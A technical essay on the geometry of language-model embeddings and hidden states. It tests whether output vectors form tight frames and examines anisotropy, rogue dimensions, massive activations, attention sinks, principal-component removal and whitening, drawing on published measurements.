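If ETF geometry helped language models, pushing a model towards that geometry should improve its predictions. Hyunjun Kim's 2026 workshop paper, *The Ψ Paradox in Extreme Superposition*, tested this on small GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare. The method adjusts the strength of a regulariser according to Ψ, a score that equals 1 for an ETF. Perplexity fell, and Ψ rose but remained far from 1. Scaling the embedding vectors to length 1, without targeting Ψ, gave most of the same improvement. Kim concludes that more uniform vector lengths probably explain most of the benefit. The experiments are very small, but they give little reason to attribute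 the improvement to ETF geometry.

### Checking the overlaps against the cone

The mean cosine provides a check on the claim that the mean squared cosine is exactly 1/d. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so if the claim holds, the mean cosine cannot exceed 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

The true limit is lower still. A mean cosine of 0.036 would require every pair of vectors to have exactly that cosine, and 50,000 vectors cannot achieve this in 768 dimensions. A mean cosine of c forces the frame operator to have an eigenvalue of at least nc. The sum of squared eigenvalues is then smallest if the other d − 1 eigenvalues share the remaining n(1 − c) equally. Dividing that sum by n² gives, for any c above 1/d,

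mean squared cosine ≥ c² + (1 − c)²/(d − 1)

Both means here include self-pairs, which changes them by only a few per cent when the vocabulary is large. The second term is close to 1/d when c is small, so the offset adds about c² to the value for evenly spread vectors.

GPT-2 small is the most direct test because Liu and colleagues included it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* gives the average cosine between its output vectors and their mean vector as 0.518. The average of the normalised vectors therefore has a component of 0.518 along the mean vector's direction, so its squared length is at least 0.518² ≈ 0.27. This squared length equals the mean cosine between output vectors. By the inequality, the mean squared cosine is at least 0.073, or 56 times 1/768. The overlaps in this model are therefore much larger than those of an ETF, whatever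 trend the four model families follow.

The mean cosine of uncentred token embeddings varies widely among more recent models. Shravan (2026) measured it in six of them in *Kronecker Embeddings*. The table applies the inequality to five of these six and to GPT-2 small, and shows the smallest possible tightness ratio for each, which is d times the mean cosine.

| Model | Width d | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine, as a multiple of 1/d | Tightness ratio |
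|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | at least 0.27 | at least 56 | at least 206 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 0.45 | at least 117 | at least 259 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.13 | at least 35 | at least 266 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 0.06 | at least 5 | at least 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.02 | at least 3 | at least 102 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 0.01 | at least 1.7 | at least 72 |

The first four models tie their input and output embeddings, so these numbers also describe their output matrices. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 have separate output matrices, and the table covers only their input embeddings. This may partly explain their low mean cosines, since the push on rare tokens acts on the output matrix.

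The sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, has a mean cosine of 0.05. Shravan nevertheless calls it about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, Llama-3.2-1B (excluding SmolLM2-135M), because its average embedding has a length of 22, compared with 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. This comparison is misleading because multiplying a whole matrix by 60 would make its average vector 60 times as long without changing the angles between its vectors.

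DeepSeek-V3 shows that the mean squared cosine can be a poor measure of how evenly directions are covered. Given the model's rounded mean cosine of 0.01, its mean squared cosine could be less than twice the value for random directions, 1/d, and the two would look the same on a noisy plot. Yet some direction gets at least about 72 times its even share of coverage. Even if the mean cosine were 0.005, the lowest value that rounds to 0.01, the ratio would be at least 36.

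None of these uncentred matrices is close to a tight frame when its rows are scaled to length 1. But the table's figures include an offset shared by all rows, which does not affect the softmax output when scores are uncapped. For an output matrix with uncapped scores, the claim worth testing is therefore that the *centred* rows form a tight frame, and the mean cosine of the original rows cannot refute it.

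### Whether the centred rows are tight

Recomputing the mean cosine after centring is of little use, because rows that add up to zero will have a mean cosine close to zero anyway. The isotropy score that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk use has a similar weakness. It compares sums of exponentials along different directions, and these sums are all nearly equal if the vectors average zero and have only small components along each direction. Vectors spread unevenly across directions can therefore still score close to 1. For example, points at ±0.1 on one axis and ±0.01 on the other score above 0.99, although the eigenvalues of their frame operator differ by a factor of 100. In the 125-million-parameter model, the score was 0.10 with Adam, 0.83 with Coupled Adam and 0.98 with SGD.

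The singular values of the same matrices, however, show that they are far from tight frames. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the frame operator, calculated from the vectors at their actual lengths, and in a tight frame they would all be equal. With Coupled Adam, the smallest singular value was 1.7% of the largest, so the largest eigenvalue was about 3,500 times the smallest. With SGD, it was about 180 times the smallest. For random normally distributed vectors with the same vocabulary size and width, it would be only about 1.6 times the smallest.

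The offset (the average token vector) is too small in these models to explain why the token vectors do not form a tight frame. It is only 3% as long as a typical row, and it contributes less to the frame operator in its own direction than an average eigenvalue. Subtracting it therefore did not produce a tight frame, and the vectors were still less evenly spread than a random set.

This is only suggestive evidence about output matrices in general. The ratio compares just the two extreme eigenvalues, and one poorly covered direction out of 768 is enough to make it very large. The ratio also depends on vector length. With Coupled Adam, frequent tokens had much longer vectors than rare ones (the correlation between length and frequency was 0.77), so a few long rows may dominate some directions. Scaling all rows to length 1 could make the coverage more even. The models had tied embeddings, so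 the output matrix also had to work as the input embedding matrix.

Word frequency may also affect the directions. Shravan cites Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that word embeddings share a few strong principal components in addition to their average, and that these components reflect frequency more than meaning. Subtracting the average does not remove these components. Unlike the average, they affect different tokens' scores by different amounts, so removing them from an output matrix would change the model's predictions.

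## Checking for rogue dimensions and massive activations

A few very large values can make hidden states look anisotropic even when the other coordinates have no preferred direction. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose values are so large on most tokens that it dominates cosine similarity, and it can push the mean cosine almost to 1. A massive activation is an extremely large value that appears in a fixed coordinate on only a few tokens, typically the first. Massive activations usually have little effect on the mean cosine, but they can account for most of the variance.

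### Splitting the mean cosine by coordinate

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d/(‖u‖‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term over random pairs of tokens to get that coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine. If all coordinates contributed equally in 768 dimensions, each would contribute about 0.13% of the total.

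They measured 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four 12-layer models: GPT-2, BERT, the BERT variant RoBERTa, and XLNet. These are the results for the most anisotropic layer of each model:

| Model | Layer | Mean cosine | Share of the top coordinate | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
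| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180. The others average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

GPT-2's middle layers are less extreme. The top three coordinates contribute between 67% and 79% in layers 2 to 10. In the embedding layer, the mean cosine is already 0.48, but the top three coordinates contribute only about 5% each. The offset of GPT-2's token embeddings is therefore spread across many coordinates, so rogue dimensions cannot explain it.

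A coordinate can contribute most of the mean cosine even when the remaining coordinates are also anisotropic. If every hidden state is close to (10, 1), for example, the first coordinate contributes 99% of the mean cosine, but the vectors still all point the same way without it. Testing the remaining coordinates therefore requires removing the dominant one and recomputing the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors, the mean cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models. Rogue dimensions therefore explain most, but not all, of the anisotropy in these models.

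The same coordinates determine which tokens look similar. In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities computed without the top coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising hidden states before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's average over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. They compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Standardising improved the agreement in all layers except the early ones of BERT. Subtracting the average alone was often enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much between tokens that they still dominate the cosines after centring.

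Standardising is less suitable for testing a tight-frame theory. It makes the average vector zero, so a low mean cosine is expected afterwards. It also changes the angles between the feature directions by dividing each coordinate by a different number. For example, halving the first coordinate of the three colour vectors changes the eigenvalues of their frame operator from 3/2 and 3/2 to 3/8 and 3/2, so the vectors no longer form a tight frame.

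### Switching rogue dimensions off

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT does not work without its rogue dimensions, so these dimensions are more than a measurement nuisance. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scale and shift for each coordinate. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

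Kovaleva and colleagues set the LayerNorm scales and shifts of two outlier coordinates in BERT to zero in all 12 layers, changing only 48 parameters. The model's loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when they zeroed two random coordinates instead. In versions of BERT fine-tuned for a task, scores fell by 10 to 44 points on most benchmarks. Zeroing the outlier coordinates also spread the hidden states more evenly, so the researchers suspect that these coordinates cause the hidden states to cluster in a narrow cone.

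Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time in the last four layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. Kovaleva and colleagues had seen more damage, but they disabled their coordinates in every layer. When they did so only in BERT's last layer, they too saw little damage. Together the results suggest that the large values matter mainly for the computations of the layers that follow.

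The tasks also don't require this dependence, which the network acquired in training. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, BERT lost less than three points on every benchmark.

In newer models, some of these coordinates have an identifiable function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

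Setting the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing 36 random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outliers, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

The output matrix gives token i the score wᵢ·h, which is a sum of one term per coordinate, just as the cosine is. In the outlier coordinates, the entries of wᵢ tend to increase with the token's frequency, so a large value of h there raises the scores of common tokens. For the tokens whose scores rise most, the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When a rarer word fits the context better, the other coordinates outweigh the outliers.

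This arrangement resembles the always-on feature from the earlier example, if that feature represents a general preference for common words. But Macocco and colleagues did not find this arrangement in every model. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers, so a coordinate can be very large and still have little effect on the predictions.

Rogue dimensions can also contain task-specific information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that they persist after fine-tuning and that a single one can be enough to perform a task with few errors. Deleting them before studying a model's features may therefore remove some of those features.

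### Token frequency as a cause

Token frequency also seems to play a part in how rogue dimensions arise. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that in BERT and RoBERTa the values in these coordinates correlate with the frequency of the token the model is reading. (In the newer models of Macocco and colleagues, the relevant frequency is that of the token the model predicts.)

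To test whether token frequency plays a causal role, Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models from the same starting weights and measured their accuracy on an inference benchmark. Disabling the most important outlier coordinate reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% in a model trained on ordinary text, but only from 76.8% to 74.4% in one trained on text where rare tokens had replaced many of the frequent ones. This supports a causal role for frequency, although the replacements also made the text less coherent, and there was only one model per condition.

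The third model was trained on only about a tenth as many separator tokens, which mark the ends of sentences and are among the most frequent tokens in the training data. Puccetti and colleagues think the separator contributes to the effect. But this model depended on its main outlier even more than the first did, and its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4% without it, so a very frequent separator does not seem to be necessary.

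Frequency in a vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same researchers found outlier coordinates in an image transformer. Disabling two of them reduced the model's accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

### Extreme values on a few tokens

In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of a short sentence contain about 40,000 numbers with a median magnitude of 0.2. Up to four of them are far larger, and the largest is 2,622. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden states in that layer (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). The largest they report for Mixtral-8x7B is 7,100, and in Llama 2 70B some exceed 15,000.

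These values always occur in the same few coordinates, which are 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B. Which tokens have them depends on the model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, various delimiters, and some words such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

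Massive activations appear abruptly, stay nearly constant over most of the layers, and shrink in the last few. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they last from layer 2 to layer 30.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs its massive activations by changing the four values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting each to its average over 100 texts left the perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and hardly changed the accuracy. The model therefore needs the large values but not their small variations from text to text, so they work like constants.

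The comparison is also a reason for caution about the experiments on rogue dimensions, most of which set coordinates to zero. A large loss of accuracy after zeroing may only mean that later layers depend on a certain constant. To test whether a coordinate contains information about the text, one has to replace its values with their average.

Massive activations and rogue dimensions need not occur in the same coordinates. Sun and colleagues used a standard definition of coordinates that are large on many tokens and found 10 such coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of them had massive activations.

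### From spike to attention sink

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, made up of 64 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the spikes to block 4, the feed-forward part of the second layer. That block adds huge values to a few coordinates of certain tokens. Later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the spikes remain in the residual stream until block 62 cancels them with values of the opposite sign.

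A feed-forward block in a Llama model computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a smooth gating function, and multiplies the results. For the tokens that develop spikes, the gating function changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate k is then approximately a quadratic function of the normalised hidden state x:

output k ≈ xᵀSₖx

where the matrix Sₖ depends only on the block's weights. In the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue λₖ of this matrix is far larger than the rest. If s is the matching unit eigenvector, then

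output k ≈ λₖ(s·x)²

A token twice as well aligned with s thus gets a spike four times as large. Since the spike coordinates all have nearly the same s, they spike on the same tokens, in nearly fixed ratios set by the λₖ.

The first token is well aligned with s because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns almost any token towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of the tokens produced a spike. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

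*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sudden rise in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The feed-forward block produces most of the rise. The normalisation before it also contributes, because the first token is large in the coordinates that the learned scale enlarges most. After layer 7, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction whatever the text, and it changes little until late in the network.

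Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B builds up its spikes in two successive layers, rather than in the single layer the title refers to. This particular kind of feed-forward block is not essential either. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with other designs, including one with only attention blocks, and all of them developed large values, though some of these values were much smaller.

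The next attention block receives a normalised version of the spike. For example, a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, two spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, and all other values around 0.3 has a length of about 3,000. RMSNorm rescales it to a length of √4,096 = 64 (leaving aside the learned scale), so the spikes become about 55 and 32 and the other values about 0.006. In a token without spikes, the same values of 0.3 would become 1. Normalisation therefore almost erases whatever was specific to the token, and the attention block receives nearly identical inputs for any two tokens with spikes.

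Their key vectors are nearly identical too. In many attention heads, the queries of other tokens match this constant key better than ordinary keys, so the softmax gives it most of the attention. A token that attracts attention regardless of its relevance is called an attention sink. Shi, Wang and colleagues found that sinks start in the layer right after the spike appears.

Attention to a sink has little effect on the text's content because the sink's value vector, which is the part a head passes on, is small and almost constant, so a head can use the sink when its output would not be useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues supported this explanation by giving each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value. The model performed as well as the standard one but developed no massive activations.

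Sinks do not need spikes, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter models and trained each on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
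| Separate squashing function for each coordinate | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |

The models without large spikes had just as many sinks and predicted text at least as well. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, and the usual normalisation encourages them. A trained model depends on them only because its later layers have adapted to them.

### How one token can dominate the spectrum

A spike can account for most of the spectrum of a layer's hidden states. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for the matrix X whose rows are the hidden states of one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

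σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is the average squared cosine between x₀ and the other hidden states, weighted by their squared lengths.

For every unit vector u, σ₁² is at least ‖Xu‖², the sum of the squared inner products of u with the rows of X. If u points in the direction of x₀, the first row contributes M, and every other row xᵢ contributes ‖xᵢ‖²cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is its angle with x₀. The other rows together contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

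All the squared singular values together add up to M + R, so the top direction has a share of at least

(M + αR)/(M + R)

In Llama 2 7B, a single activation of 2,622 gives its hidden state a squared length of about 6.9 million. Suppose the text has 999 other tokens, whose hidden states each have a squared length of 1,000. The top direction then accounts for at least 87% of the total squared length, even if every other hidden state is perpendicular to it.

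The theorem holds however the other 999 hidden states are arranged, even if they are perfectly isotropic. A layer can therefore have an extremely uneven spectrum because of one token in a thousand.

Subtracting the average hidden state does not help. If a fraction q of the tokens have the spike, the spike adds q(1 − q)M to the variance along its direction. With q = 1/1,000, this is about 6,900, compared with a total variance of at most 1,000 for the other tokens. The top principal component again accounts for about 87% of the variance, and IsoScore is almost zero.

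The mean cosine, by contrast, does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. Only 0.2% of pairs in this example include the token with the spike, so they can change the average by at most 0.004. In Timkey and van Schijndel's 128-token texts, first tokens appear in about 1.6% of pairs and can change the mean cosine by at most 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel also measured the other tokens separately in layers 2 to 11, where the mean cosine was still 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so first tokens did not cause those cones.

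Averaging over the tokens of a sentence removes this protection, because every average includes part of the spike. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a value of 2,622 on the first token adds 131 to the average. If the other 19 tokens have independent directions and a squared length of 1,000 each, together they add a length of only about 7 in other directions. The averages of two unrelated sentences like this then have a cosine of about 0.997.

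Some earlier measurements may therefore need rechecking. Holmström and colleagues found that two principal components account for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. This model develops spikes on almost any first token, so the spikes alone could produce this result if the sample included first tokens. They could also explain the model's mean cosine of 0.99, but only if the vectors were averages or a large part of the sample had spikes.

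Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also checked the theorem in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The spectrum became concentrated in the same layers in which the first token's activations grew. They then stopped the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token. Their measure of how evenly the spectrum is spread stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This is good evidence that the spike causes most of the concentration in that model. The spectrum was still far from flat without the spike, though, since a flat spectrum would score 1.

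### Large coordinates without massive activations

Separating spikes from rogue dimensions matters because a model can have one without the other, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They use the term residual sink for a rogue dimension, meaning a coordinate with persistently large values on most tokens.

They compared four large models:

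| Model | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | No | Yes |

Every attention head in GPT-OSS has a learned sink that lets it attend to nothing, so the model doesn't need a real token with a constant key. Qwen3-Next gets a similar effect from a gate that can shrink a head's output, and the model's largest activation is only 38.5. Even so, certain coordinates in both models are much larger than the others on most tokens.

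Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues disagree about GPT-OSS, reporting massive activations on the first token of its 20-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the model still needs these activations because its learned sinks have no value vectors. The two groups may be using different criteria, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure the length of the whole hidden state, while Qiu and colleagues look for extreme individual values after averaging over the layers. Qwen3-Next is the clearer example of residual sinks without massive activations.

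Qiu and colleagues argue that a residual sink lets the model rescale the rest of the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one with the value 64 and the others with a typical size of 1. The large coordinate raises the mean square from about 1 to about 2, so RMSNorm divides every coordinate by about √2, which shrinks the others by about 29%. Changing the large value changes how much the others shrink.

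RMSNorm's learned scale then shrinks the large coordinate to almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues found that this scale is far smaller for such coordinates than for others, for instance 0.006 instead of about 1. In the example, the 64 becomes 45 after the division and 0.27 after multiplication by the learned scale. If the other coordinates vary independently around zero, the mean cosine is about 0.5 in the residual stream but practically zero after the normalisation layer.

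To test whether models benefit from this rescaling, they trained 2-billion-parameter models. In a model with gated attention, which should have few massive activations, limiting every value in the residual stream to 10 raised the loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.960. Replacing the large coordinates with an explicit gate after each normalisation layer reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss to 1.951. So the rescaling seems useful, but models do not need a rogue dimension for it.

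Removing normalisation altogether had a much worse effect. Replacing it with a squashing function on each coordinate raised the loss by 0.26, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no harm from a similar change. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, at which the version without normalisation could not train, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003.

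The two phenomena can also occur in the same coordinate. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. Deleting it would remove both effects, so the deletion wouldn't show which one had caused the anisotropy.

### A check in two steps

It is therefore best to remove tokens before coordinates. The check starts with the mean cosine similarity and the top component's share of the variance in one layer's residual stream.

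1. Leave the first token and all delimiters out of the sample, and compute both measures again. The model must still read these tokens, since removing them from the text would only make another token the first. In models like Mixtral, where words such as "and" can have spikes, it is safer to leave out every token with a value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. If the analysis uses sentence averages, this step has to come before the averaging.
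2. Compute each coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine and its variance, remove the few largest by either measure, and compute both measures again. Variance matters because a coordinate that averages zero adds little to the mean cosine but can still dominate the spectrum. Removing the same number of random coordinates provides a comparison.

The table shows the check's results for three artificial sets of hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each. All three start from independent random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Each cell gives the mean cosine, followed by the top component's share of the variance.

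| Added to the noise | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,622 in one coordinate, on one token in 1,000 | 0.00, 63% | 0.00, 0.02% | 0.00, 0.02% |
| 64 in one coordinate, on every token | 0.50, 0.02% | 0.50, 0.02% | 0.00, 0.02% |
| 1 in every coordinate, on every token | 0.50, 0.02% | 0.50, 0.02% | 0.50, 0.02% |

The check finds the massive activation in the first row and the rogue dimension in the second. It misses the cause in the third row, where the offset lies along a single direction but no coordinate stands out. GPT-2's embedding layer has such an offset. If the anisotropy remains after both steps, the next step is to remove the average vector or the top principal components, which need not line up with any coordinate.

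## Removing outliers and testing what remains

Defenders of the tight-frame account can also remove the average vector or the top principal components. They concede that a few directions are exceptional but claim that the feature directions form a tight frame in the rest of the space. This can be true, as in the cone that hides a tight frame. But removing the strongest directions makes almost any dictionary look more even, so the defence is weak unless they remove only a few directions and choose the number beforehand.

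### The removal test

The test applies to a dictionary of n feature directions in d dimensions.

1. Choose k, the number of directions to remove, before looking at any eigenvalues.
2. Scale every feature direction to length 1, compute the frame operator F, and find its k leading eigenvectors u₁ to uₖ.
3. Project these directions out by replacing each wᵢ with wᵢ − (u₁·wᵢ)u₁ − … − (uₖ·wᵢ)uₖ, and scale the result back to length 1.
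4. Compute the eigenvalues of the new frame operator in the remaining d − k dimensions, and divide them by their average, n/(d − k).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with n random unit vectors in d dimensions, and compare the two lists.

For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions, a defender might allow one exception per hundred dimensions, or k = 8. Removing these lowers the largest eigenvalue of the random set from 1.38 to about 1.36 times the average.

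The table shows the tightness ratio for two artificial spectra in 768 dimensions. In the first, eight eigenvalues are 50 times as large as the other 760. In the second, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/j. Every vector is assumed to lose the same share of its length, so rescaling does not affect the ratio.

| Directions removed | Eight spikes | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 106 |
| 1 | 35 | 62 |
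| 8 | 1 | 19 |
| 76 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 384 | 1 | 1.4 |

A few spikes above a flat spectrum support the defence if k is large enough to remove them all. Removing only one of the eight spikes makes the ratio slightly worse, because the average eigenvalue falls while the largest stays the same.

The defence fails because the decay is slow and has no break where the exceptions end. The ratio is still 1.4 after half the space is removed. Someone who could choose k after seeing the results might still present 1.4 as a success.

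A real dictionary that passes will end up near the random baseline of 1.36, not at 1. This would support the claim that its directions are evenly spread, but the claim that training spread them out would require a spectrum flatter than the random one.

Rescaling in step 3 can create false support for a tight frame. If a feature direction lies almost entirely within the removed directions, what remains is mostly estimation error, which rescaling enlarges to full length. These errors tend to point in random directions, and a large set of random vectors is nearly a tight frame. Reporting how much of their squared length the vectors kept, and repeating the test without those that lost nearly all of it, would help detect this problem.

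The test also concerns only a single tight frame. If a dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces, its eigenvalues can take many values and may resemble a slow decay. Testing the weaker claim that the dictionary splits this way requires checking whether each wᵢ is an eigenvector of F.

### Subtracting the mean and removing top components

If w̄ is the average of the n feature directions, the centred directions have the frame operator

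F − n w̄w̄ᵀ

The subtracted matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue. By the standard interlacing result, subtracting it cannot push the largest eigenvalue below the old second largest, the second below the old third, and so on. Centring can therefore remove at most one spike, and dropping D principal components afterwards can remove at most D more.

Fine-tuning experiments in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* show that centring may do little to reduce anisotropy. Penalising the mean cosine similarity of the last hidden states in three BERT-type models mainly shifted the mean of those states. They remained anisotropic, scoring only 0.004 to 0.007 on a variant of IsoScore.

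Mu and Viswanath combined the two corrections in *All-but-the-Top*. They studied word2vec, GloVe and similar methods, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The average vector was a sixth to a half as long as a typical word vector. After they subtracted it, the variance fell steeply over roughly the first ten of 300 principal components and was nearly constant over the rest. The defence depends on this pattern.

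Their procedure subtracts the average μ from each vector v, finds the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centred vectors, and removes the first D:

v′ = (v − μ) − (the sum of (uᵢ·(v − μ))uᵢ for i from 1 to D)

Their own formula uses uᵢ·v instead of uᵢ·(v − μ), which leaves a constant vector behind. As a rule of thumb, they set D to about d/100.

"All-but-the-Top" removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. On sentence similarity benchmarks, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.57 for GloVe, but only from 0.609 to 0.615 for word2vec. Results on word analogies hardly improved, probably because analogies depend on differences between vectors, and subtracting one vector from another already cancels the mean vector. The gains suggest that the removed components distort cosine similarity, but they do not show that the remaining vectors are evenly spread.

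In an appendix, Mu and Viswanath come closer to the removal test. They removed 20 components from word2vec and 10 from GloVe, then plotted the remaining singular values next to those of a random matrix. They describe both spectra as flat. However, they removed several times as many components as their rule recommends, and comparing plots by eye is a loose test, because the largest eigenvalue of a random set the size of word2vec (three million vectors in 300 dimensions) would be only 2% above the average.

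Researchers who apply the procedure to transformers often choose the number of components to suit the task. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), for example, treats it as a hyperparameter. Tuning the number is reasonable for improving a similarity score, but researchers testing for tightness have to fix it in advance.

### Whitening makes every dictionary tight

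Whitening multiplies each vector by F^(−1/2), the matrix with the same eigenvectors as F and the eigenvalues 1/√λₖ. The new frame operator is

(F^(−1/2)W)(F^(−1/2)W)ᵀ = F^(−1/2) F F^(−1/2) = I

This holds for every dictionary that spans the space. The fan of three colour vectors, whose eigenvalues are 2.94 and 0.06, is an example. Whitening multiplies the first coordinate by 0.58 and the second by 4.07, which turns the fan into

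(0.58, 0), (0.57, 0.71), (0.57, −0.71)

The frame operator of the whitened vectors is the identity, even though the original fan was far from tight. Tightness after whitening is therefore not evidence that the original dictionary was tight.

The lengths of the whitened vectors still depend on the dictionary. Their squares are the leverages wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, so the whitened vectors form a unit-norm tight frame, up to a common scale, only if all the leverages are equal. But the leverages are also equal in the 45-degree cone, so checking the lengths does not make whitening a valid test.

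Whitening is also far more flexible than removing a few directions. In 768 dimensions, it fits 295,296 parameters to the data, while removing eight directions requires fitting about 6,100.

Whitening can still be useful for other comparisons. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whitened hidden states before comparing how two models represent facts such as people's occupations. They computed the covariance matrix from general text, because whitening each group of facts separately would have made every group isotropic by construction.

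### Right angles in the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used whitening to decide which concepts count as perpendicular. They point out that the training loss depends on the output vectors and the last hidden states only through the predicted probabilities. For any invertible matrix A and any vector v, one can replace

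wᵢ with Awᵢ + v, and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh

without changing a single prediction. The matrix A cancels in the scores, and v adds the same amount to all of them. A suitable choice of A and v turns any output matrix whose centred rows span the space into a tight frame, so a model's predictions cannot settle whether its output vectors are tight. Earlier in the network there is less freedom, because RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length of the hidden state, and stretching the space changes that length.

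To choose among the possible geometries, Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If d of these concepts form a basis, the assumptions leave a family of inner products with d free parameters. Park and colleagues know of no principle for setting the parameters and pick a simple case, the causal inner product

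⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening. Even if the assumptions are correct, the theorem concerns d perpendicular concepts in d dimensions. It does not imply that a dictionary with more features than dimensions is tight.

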